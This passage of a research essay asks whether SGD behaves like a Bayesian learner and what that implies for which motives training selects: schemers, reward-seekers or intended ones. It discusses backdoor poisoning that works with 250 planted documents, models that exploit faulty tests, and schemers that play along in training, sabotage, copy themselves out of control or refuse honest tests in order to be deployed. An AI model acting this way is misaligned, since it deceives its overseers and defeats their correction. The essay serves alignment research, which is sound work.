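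If the hypothesis holds for large models, SGD's noise doesn't trade loss against volume as the noise in a posterior sampler must. The outcome depends instead on how far noiseless gradient descent gets in the available steps, and a small gap can survive because correcting it is slow. Suppose that one weight in a bowl-shaped loss sits a distance of 1 from its best value, and that this raises the loss by 10^-9 nats per token. Over 450,000 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the weight covers only 0.009% of the distance. To get halfway, it would need a loss gap of about 8×10^-6 nats. But if a displacement of 0.001 produced the same 10^-9 nats, the bowl's curvature would be a million times greater and the run would correct the error almost completely. Whether gradient descent removes a gap therefore depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the size of the gap. The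 specific figures don't carry over to real runs, because Adam takes relatively larger steps where gradients are small.

Later work supports the idea of a shared path, within limits. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescaled the loss curves of models of different sizes and found that the remaining differences came mainly from the random seed, which determines the starting weights and usually the order of the data. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared three runs of a 124-million-parameter model with the same seeds and the same effective learning rate (roughly, the step size relative to the size of the weights). Their loss curves differed by about 0.002 nats on average, much less than the curves of runs with different seeds did.

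Predictions vary more than loss curves do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to each possible next token. The models became similar early on, when they had learned little beyond word frequencies. They diverged between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, even though their losses kept falling. The larger models, with up to 410 million parameters, slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. On rare tokens, the finished models disagreed more than untrained ones. If there is a golden path, it constrains the loss much more tightly than it constrains predictions on rare tokens. None of these comparisons could detect a difference much below a thousandth of a nat, which is a million times the gap in question.

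### How much of the data the final weights retain

Most language model developers use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, then adds the new update. With a learning rate of 3×10^-4 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by 0.003%. An update therefore shrinks to 37% of its original size after 33,000 steps, and to about 1% after 150,000.

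*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024), by Wang and Aitchison, describes the weights as a moving average of past updates. The average reaches back over a timescale of 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps, which is 33,000 in the example, or 7% of a run with 450,000 steps. To find the timescale that gives the lowest loss, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models. As a share of the dataset, the best timescale falls from about 1 at one token per parameter to about 0.01 at a thousand. Their fitted exponent is close to −0.52, which gives these values for fifteen trillion tokens:

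| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Best timescale, as a share of the dataset | Best timescale, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,900 | 2% | 0.3 trillion |
| 70 billion | 210 | 6% | 0.9 trillion |
| 400 billion | 38 | 15% | 2.3 trillion |

These are long extrapolations from models with at most 3.3 billion parameters. The rounded endpoints that Bergsma and colleagues give imply a steeper fall, which would make the shares up to three times smaller.

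A short memory alone would not make tiny gaps harmless. A Bayesian learner that used only 2.3 trillion tokens would still get 2,300 nats of evidence from a gap of 10^-9, and one that used 0.3 trillion would get 300. The gap needed to shift the odds by a factor of e would rise from 6.7×10^-14 to 4×10^-13 for the first learner and 3×10^-12 for the second.

The moving average also describes updates, and losing an update is different from losing what the network learned from it. Each new update depends on the current weights, which earlier data shaped. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that the moving average leaves out this dependence, and they treat it as a conceptual model. When weight decay erodes a common pattern, such as subject-verb agreement, the next few batches restore it. A pattern that appears fifteen times in the whole dataset is too rare to be restored this way, and with a timescale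 of 15%, only two or three of its appearances would fall within the window.

A more direct test is to measure the finished model's loss on its training batches, in their original order. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) did this in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, for about 600 training runs of models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The weights did not retain all the data equally. The models did about as well on the early batches as on text they had never trained on, and better on batches from some later stretch. Where that stretch fell depended mainly on the AdamW timescale and the learning-rate schedule. In one model, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best-retained batches came just before the drop. The final batches were retained less well because the steps had become so small.

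They then used this result to decide where to put useful data. They trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and inserted the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into a different tenth of each run. The model that received the text at the low point of the curve had the lowest final loss on code. The posterior given a fixed collection of separate documents doesn't depend on their order, so a posterior sampler would do equally well with all ten arrangements.

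### The width of the posterior

Posterior samples have a further property that one can compare with real training runs: they all have almost exactly the same loss. In singular learning theory, the share of weight space within ε of the minimum loss grows like ε^λ. The share at an excess loss of exactly ε (strictly, in a thin slice around it) then grows like ε^(λ−1). Multiplying by the likelihood factor exp(−nε) gives the posterior density of the excess loss:

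p(ε) ∝ ε^(λ−1) × exp(−nε)

This is a gamma distribution. Its mean, λ/n, is the excess already calculated for an ordinary minimum (half a nat per parameter in total), and its standard deviation is √λ/n. For a network with 4×10^11 parameters, λ is at most 2×10^11, so at fifteen trillion tokens the mean excess loss is at most 0.013 nats per token and the standard deviation is at most 3×10^-8. The spread is this narrow because the random variations in billions of small errors nearly cancel.

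These figures are for loss on the training data, but researchers usually report loss on new text. In an ordinary bowl, the spread of the population loss is √3 times as large, or twice as large if each run also gets a fresh dataset. Neither factor matters much compared with the measured differences.

### How much repeated runs differ

Few developers train a large model more than once, but some smaller experiments repeat a run with different seeds. The best measurements come from *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers needed to distinguish training methods whose losses differed by a few thousandths of a nat, and they ran nearly every configuration with three seeds. Their results fill the last two rows of the table. The first row comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and the second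 from *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), where the three runs also used different samples of text. The last column gives √λ/n with λ at its maximum.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard deviation of final loss (nats) | Largest posterior spread (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 200 million | 0.008 | 6×10^-5 |
| 1.5 billion | 1 billion, repeated 12 to 20 times | 0.0002 to 0.003 | 3×10^-5 |
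| 360 million | 14 to 55 billion | 0.0004 to 0.0014 | 2×10^-7 to 9×10^-7 |
| 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 5×10^-7 |

The posterior figures in the first two rows are nominal, because the asymptotic formula is unreliable for models with more parameters than distinct tokens. In the last row, the measured spread is 200 to 1,000 times the posterior's. A difference of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to about 5 million nats over 51 billion tokens, so the posterior odds between two runs that differ by this much would be enormous if their solutions were equally complex.

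Changing the order of the data is enough to produce most of this variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed.

Nobody has published a comparable set of repeated runs at fifteen trillion tokens. The spread seems to shrink with scale. But even if it shrank in proportion to the number of tokens, the figures for the 1.3-billion-parameter model would fall only to between 3×10^-7 and 1.7×10^-6, still at least ten times the limit of 3×10^-8 for a much larger network.

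The spread in loss across seeds seems more likely to come from seeds reaching different solutions, or stopping at different distances from them, than from SGD sampling a hotter posterior. Raising the temperature increases the spread and the mean excess loss by the same factor, so the mean stays at √λ times the spread. With λ at its maximum for 1.3 billion parameters, a spread of 0.0001 nats would imply a mean excess of 2.5 nats, more than the model's entire loss of about 2.4. A single hot region could explain the data only if its effective λ were hundreds of times smaller.

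There are several reasons to treat the comparison as rough:

- Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.
- A finite test set adds its own error. Two posterior samples of the 1.3-billion-parameter model could disagree by about 0.2 nats on a typical token, which on a test set of ten million tokens would separate their measured losses by about 7×10^-5. That could account for much of the smallest spread in the table, but not for the larger ones.
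- Evaluation isn't perfectly repeatable. When Hu and colleagues evaluated their 360-million-parameter models a second time, some results moved by as much as 0.0018 nats, more than the spread between seeds.
- The solutions may differ in complexity. A difference of about 200,000 in λ, or 0.03% of its maximum, would offset the 5 million nats. The runs could then be about equally probable, though only if complexity happened to compensate for loss each time.

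*Straight to Zero* (2025) evaluated five runs of a 111-million-parameter model on 1.1 billion tokens, which avoided most of the sampling error from the test set. The loss varied very little between runs, except at the highest constant learning rates, where it sometimes spiked and didn't fully recover. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public collection of this kind, has ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Two of its 410-million-parameter runs also had loss spikes, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. A posterior sampler would practically never return such a solution when better ones of similar complexity were available.

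Runs with similar losses can behave quite differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models trained with different seeds and found agreement of only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. The models' average loss on Wikipedia text was fairly stable across seeds, but their scores on many benchmarks were not, even when the data order was the same in every run.

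The variation between random seeds is greatest on text that training barely covers. Hu and colleagues trained on C4, a collection of web pages that excludes every page containing a curly bracket, and therefore most computer code. Three training runs of the same 360-million-parameter model, each with a different seed, had losses within 0.0015 nats of one another on C4 text, but 0.06 to 0.1 nats apart on code, mathematics and scientific papers.

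### How few examples can matter

Even with seed noise of 0.0001 nats, pretraining can pick up much smaller differences in loss. The loss is a sum over many things a model has or hasn't learned, and every run may learn the same rare fact even though their total losses differ for other reasons.

The clearest evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught an unusual response to a particular phrase. Models of every size learned the response from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. The number required was roughly the same regardless of dataset size.

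The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. As an illustration, suppose that learning the response saves 1 nat on each of them:

| Training tokens | Planted tokens, share of the dataset | Average gap, ΔL (nats per token) | Total evidence, nΔL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.007% | 7×10^-5 | 420,000 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.6×10^-6 | 420,000 |
| 15 trillion (not tested) | 0.000003% | 2.8×10^-8 | 420,000 |

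The number of documents required stayed between 100 and 250 while the dataset grew by a factor of 43. If SGD ignored every gap below some fixed average, the number required would also have grown by a factor of 43. A fixed threshold in the total loss difference, nΔL, fits the results much better. Bayes' rule also depends on the total, so in this respect the result supports the argument from tiny gaps. At 260 billion tokens, SGD reliably picked up a difference that, assuming 1 nat per token, averaged well below the variation between seeds in models of around a billion parameters.

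Many other learners would also need a constant number of examples, so the result isn't evidence for Bayesian learning in particular. How a document changes the weights depends on that document and the current weights, not on how many other documents the dataset contains. Any procedure in which 250 such updates are enough to establish a response, and in which unrelated text does little to undo them, will show the same pattern. Bayes' rule gives a slightly different prediction, because its complexity penalty grows with log n. But log n rises by only 17% between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, which is too little for an experiment with 100, 250 and 500 documents to detect.

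SGD was probably also less sensitive than an ideal Bayesian learner. On the same assumption, 100 documents supply 168,000 nats, enough to offset the prior penalty on a rule about 240,000 bits long. A link between one phrase and one type of response should be much shorter, although nobody knows how many bits it takes up in a network's weights. If evidence grew sublinearly, with α = 0.3 and every token counted separately, the required number of documents would have tripled across the tested range. That is slightly more than the results allow, unless the larger models compensated by learning from fewer examples.

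The planted documents were an easy case in another respect, because they all taught the same thing. The quirk on one token in a billion is decisive for the posterior, but it involves less than a tenth as many tokens as the 100 documents that had no effect. A small loss difference spread over all fifteen trillion tokens would be even harder for SGD to pick up, because in every batch it would be much smaller than the random differences between two models' predictions.

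Changing the order of the data could distinguish a Bayesian learner from one that only counts recent examples. Researchers could scatter 250 harmless documents about an invented town through the first tenth of one training run and the last tenth of another. A Bayesian learner would reach the same posterior in both runs. If the moving-average picture is right, the first model should be much worse at predicting facts about the town, and the difference should grow as the runs get longer relative to the optimizer's timescale.

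## What the argument implies about a trained model's motives

Learning facts about an invented town lowers a model's loss on particular tokens, so training can favor a model that has learned them. Motives are harder to select for, because a reward-seeker, a schemer and a model that pursues the goal its developers intended can all give identical outputs.

### Where training separates them

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a model that learns to write code by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score that a second network gives its answers. Some of the test cases are wrong. An intended model writes correct code and fails those tests, while a reward-seeker finds a way to pass them. A schemer also passes them, because a low score might lead training to change its goals. So the intended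 model scores lower than the other two wherever the grading departs from what the developers want. If 1% of tasks contain a wrong test, and passing it is worth one point, the intended model scores 0.01 points lower per task on average.

A reward-seeker and a schemer give the same answers while the schemer is waiting to act on its own goals. The schemer scores lower if its extra reasoning takes capacity away from the task, or if it takes risks such as copying itself out of its developers' control. If the extra reasoning puts the schemer 0.0001 points per task below the reward-seeker, the schemer still scores 0.0099 points above the intended model.

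Pretraining has no such reward, only the loss on the next token. There the three models tie unless a motive makes predictions worse.

### The cost of ulterior reasoning

Carlsmith counts the extra reasoning that scheming requires against schemers. A schemer has to decide to play along in training, then keep checking whether it is time to act. It may also sabotage its developers' work and hide the evidence, though it can avoid that effort by waiting. Carlsmith finds it plausible that deciding to play along is easy. Checking seems harder to him, because developers can set traps and a schemer that thinks too much about escape risks doing worse on its task.

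He estimated that that decision would use 0.1% of the network's computation, while a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of its parameters, or a million in a network with a trillion. In some of his other rough estimates, the saving is closer to 100 parameters. Converting the 0.1% into nats requires an assumption about how loss depends on capacity. Suppose that the network's limited size adds 0.1 nats per token to its loss, that this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of size, and that diverting 0.1% of the computation raises the loss as much as removing 0.1% of the network. The loss then rises by 0.1 × 0.001/3, or about 3.3×10^-5 nats, on each token where the schemer reasons about its plans.

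The table shows what this adds up to over fifteen trillion tokens for a schemer otherwise identical to its rival. The last two columns give the reduction in complexity that would offset that total, first as program length and then as a number of ordinary parameters, each of which adds half a unit to λ.

| Share of tokens with ulterior reasoning | Loss gap, ΔL (nats per token) | Total, nΔL (nats) | Offsetting saving (bits) | Offsetting saving (parameters) |
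|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3×10^-5 | 500 million | 720 million | 33 million |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3×10^-7 | 5 million | 7.2 million | 330,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3×10^-9 | 50,000 | 72,000 | 3,300 |
| 1 in a million | 3.3×10^-11 | 500 | 720 | 33 |

If a schemer reasons about its plans on every token, the resulting increase in loss far outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, even one that saves a million parameters. With that saving, the two balance when the schemer reasons on about 3% of tokens. With a saving of 100 parameters, they balance at about three tokens in a million. Carlsmith's argument therefore holds for a Bayesian learner if the reasoning is frequent, but fails if it is rare enough.

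People who worry most about schemers tend to expect scheming to require very little extra computation. A capable model might need to notice only once that playing along serves its goal, and could store that conclusion instead of deriving it again. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion takes up parameters or memory, so the schemer would use less computation but be more complex. He concedes that his figures may not apply to a model that reasons about its plans in parallel with the task. If that reasoning used only capacity the task left idle, the loss gap would be zero.

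SGD may fail to act on even a loss difference that would be decisive for a Bayesian learner. In the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents failed to teach a model a response. If learning that response would have reduced the loss by 1 nat per token, the documents supplied 168,000 nats of evidence for it. A scheming model that reasoned about its scheme on one token in 10,000 would add less than a third of that amount to the total loss, spread over 1.5 billion tokens.

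Carlsmith also mentions a disadvantage that doesn't depend on explicit reasoning. If two people stacked bricks for a million years, one for the money and the other for love of bricks, he would bet on the second, because that person's tastes and habits suit the work. A similar handicap in a schemer could affect every token and produce a much larger gap. He calls the argument speculative and puts little weight on it.

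### When the motives tie

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "cognitive patterns" for the computations inside a network that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns whose actions earn reward. A pattern is therefore "fit" to the extent that the behavior it produces in training gives it influence over the deployed model.

Several kinds of motive would make a model about equally fit in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being selected. Schemers want something that being selected would help them get. "Kludges" are collections of narrow drives, such as passing tests and getting high ratings from the judging network, that together produce top-scoring behavior. Because training scores don't distinguish these motives, their relative odds depend on the prior, and training on more tasks of the same kind doesn't change those odds.

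Mallen and Shlegeris use "prior" loosely, for everything that favors a motive apart from its score, and the considerations they list conflict. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, so counting goals favors schemers. Narrow drives need little reasoning, but a single general goal may take fewer parameters. A schemer also has to represent that it seeks reward only as a means, and Redwood Research suggests that this representation might weaken because training never uses it, leaving a fitness-seeker. The prior may also favor intended motives, because developers describe them to the model and pretraining teaches it to imitate people. Nobody has estimated these effects in nats.

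According to the free-energy formula, more data still matters when two regions of weight space score equally well. The odds shift towards the region with the lower λ in proportion to n^Δλ, so doubling the data multiplies them by 2^Δλ. More data of the same kind would therefore make a Bayesian learner's solution simpler, whether or not the simpler motive is the intended one.

Unlike a Bayesian posterior, the result of SGD can depend on the path training takes, so SGD could also settle a tie in favor of whichever motive improves sooner. *Physics of RL* (2026) describes a toy model in which a network can reach perfect scores either by reasoning about how the grader works or by learning each task directly. Whichever approach earns more reward early on gets more practice. If reasoning about the grader starts with an advantage and transfers between tasks at least as well as direct skill does, adding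 more varied tasks lets it win from a lower starting probability. The post presents this as a hypothesis to test and warns against taking the details too seriously. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, makes the related point that the final solution can depend on which strategies a model happens to try first.

Developers can distinguish between some motives that fit the training data equally well by testing for behavior that ordinary training never elicits. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even though it knows the developers will then try to remove the tendency. A schemer may turn it down to be deployed. Developers could learn more about which of these two motives a model has from a few such tests than from millions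 of further coding tasks, as long as the model believes the offer.

### How much data post-training supplies

If reinforcement learning shapes a model's motives, the natural unit for n is the rollout, one complete attempt at a task. Published runs have far fewer rollouts than the fifteen trillion tokens used in pretraining. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained a model for 460 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem, for a total of about 471,000 rollouts. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) used 200 steps of the same size, or about 205,000 rollouts. It notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 went through thousands of steps.

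Industrial batches are larger. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used a batch size of 8,192, presumably 16 attempts at each of 512 prompts, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) kept the same setting. A thousand steps at that size would give about 8 million rollouts, while pretraining has nearly two million times as many tokens.

Each rollout may also carry little information. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a pretraining token supplies about 3 bits for most of a run. A pass-or-fail grade supplies at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time, though the attempt may take from 10,000 to more than a million tokens. On his figures, fifteen trillion tokens supply up to 4.5×10^13 bits, while 471,000 pass-or-fail grades supply at most 471,000, about a hundred million times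 fewer. In an exchange collected in *sft v rl* (2025), Susan Zhang observes that this limit comes from grading only the finished answer and that grading intermediate steps would supply more information, so the limit isn't inherent in reinforcement learning.

These totals exaggerate how much the difference matters for a model's motives. Ord points out that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, has little value, whereas success or failure nearly always matters to the task. For example, a grade that rewards cheating directly affects whether a model learns to cheat.

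A small amount of information can also be enough to change a model's behavior when pretraining has already supplied most of the ability needed. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 math word problems by adjusting just 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The 13 numbers occupy 208 bits, equivalent to a prior penalty of 144 nats. If switching a model from one motive to another took as little information, post-training would need only modest evidence to do it. But the 13 numbers act through billions of existing weights, in a model that was already good at math and may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

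Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, which again means minimizing loss per token. The olympiad project used 338,000 examples of under 8,000 tokens each, or at most 2.7 billion tokens in total, so the loss gap that shifts the odds by a factor of e rises to at least 3.7×10^-10 nats per token. Larger projects use many more examples. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning* estimates that one model of the same size was fine-tuned on 26.6 million.

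### Regret in place of loss

Reward isn't a log-probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to it directly. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the amount by which a model's average reward falls short of the best its network could achieve. They weight each setting of the network's parameters by its prior times exp(−n × regret), where n is the number of rollouts. Because a model's behavior determines which rollouts it sees, they reweight each rollout according to how likely the setting being evaluated was to produce it.

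Watanabe's formula then carries over, and with it the crossover from simpler solutions to better-scoring ones as n grows.

The theorem requires that no possible rollout earn more than the best policy's expected reward from the same starting point. This holds when actions have predictable effects and the network can represent the best policy. It is doubtful that it holds for a language model dealing with users and unreliable software.

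Unlike a loss in nats, regret also has no natural scale. Doubling every reward would double the exponent. With one point of reward counted as one nat, and n = 471,000, the hypothetical gaps between the three models come to:

| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap (points per task) | n × gap (nats) | Reduction in λ that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Intended model | 0.01 | 4,700 | 360 |
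| Schemer | Intended model | 0.0099 | 4,700 | 357 |
| Reward-seeker | Schemer | 0.0001 | 47 | 3.6 |

The penalty for scheming is decisive only if the reward-seeker and the schemer are almost equally complex. The penalty for the intended model is a hundred times larger, though a simpler implementation could still offset this.

Elliott and colleagues tested the qualitative prediction that agents should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Their agent was a mouse that had to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, with more reward for getting there sooner. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in others it could be anywhere. The mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs with the same settings, the average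 estimate of λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Regret fell sharply at each transition.

A designer who stopped training at the second stage would have a mouse that pursues the wrong goal. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, seeking the cheese and seeking the corner work equally well, and earlier work on the same environment found that the mouse learns to seek the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

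λ differs by about 203 between the last two stages. If the policies differed by 0.01 points per rollout, the formula would put the crossover at about 250,000 rollouts, between the sizes of the two research runs. If they differed by 0.001 points, the crossover would be at about 3 million. Nobody knows the corresponding λ for motives in a language model.

The experiment supports the order of the stages more than the formula for their timing. Elliott and colleagues didn't calculate when the posterior would switch, and under some settings the mouse skipped the middle stage. They leave the relation between their posterior and SGD as an open problem. The estimate of λ drifted down during the final stage while the mouse's behavior stayed the same. They attribute this to SGD finding simpler ways to implement the policy.

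An experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can leave a model with a strategy that earns much less reward than another. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) gave a language model with half a billion parameters multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When half or more of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. If half the hints are right, following them earns an average of 0.5 points per problem, while solving the problems earns 1. Over the run's 12,800 rollouts that gap comes to 6,400 nats, yet the model settled on the worse strategy. It may have been unable to solve the problems, since it had to answer with a single letter and no working.

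Soubki and colleagues explain the change with an equation from evolutionary biology. In one training step, the average level of any fixed trait of a model's outputs changes by the covariance between that trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each output's probability. Hint-following spread because answers that followed hints were correct more often than the model's other answers. The equation compares answers with those the model already gives, whereas the posterior compares a solution with every alternative the network could implement.

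### Low slack and a flawed reward

If training left very little slack, a model's motives would be easier to predict, and training would strongly disfavor a schemer even if its extra reasoning lost it only 0.0001 points per task.

The same pressure would also remove a model with the intended motives if it refused to exploit bad tests. Mallen and Shlegeris expect intended motives to generally score below the maximum, because rewards rarely match intentions exactly and the mismatch will probably grow as tasks get harder. Slack in training may partly protect these motives now. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. For the same reason, Mallen and Shlegeris treat a motive's score as crucial but not overriding.

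Developers can try to close the gap by fixing the grading or changing the instructions. Developers who use "inoculation prompting" tell the model during training that it may do whatever the grader rewards. Exploiting a bad test is then no longer disobedient, so a model that follows instructions can score as well as a reward-seeker, and the prior determines which is more likely.

Using signs of misconduct as a training signal is riskier. Redwood Research warns that a reward-seeker trained on honest tests might learn only to disbelieve them, and that selecting against visible reward-seeking could favor schemers or models that seek influence for its own sake. With little slack, a model that passes the tests without having good motives would do as well as one that has them.

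How accurate the grading has to be depends on which model the intended model is compared with. If a schemer's reasoning lowers its score by 0.0001 points per task, and it gains a one-point advantage on each task that rewards something its developers didn't want, the intended model outscores it only if fewer than one task in 10,000 is of that kind. A reward-seeker without the reasoning penalty still scores at least as well as either.
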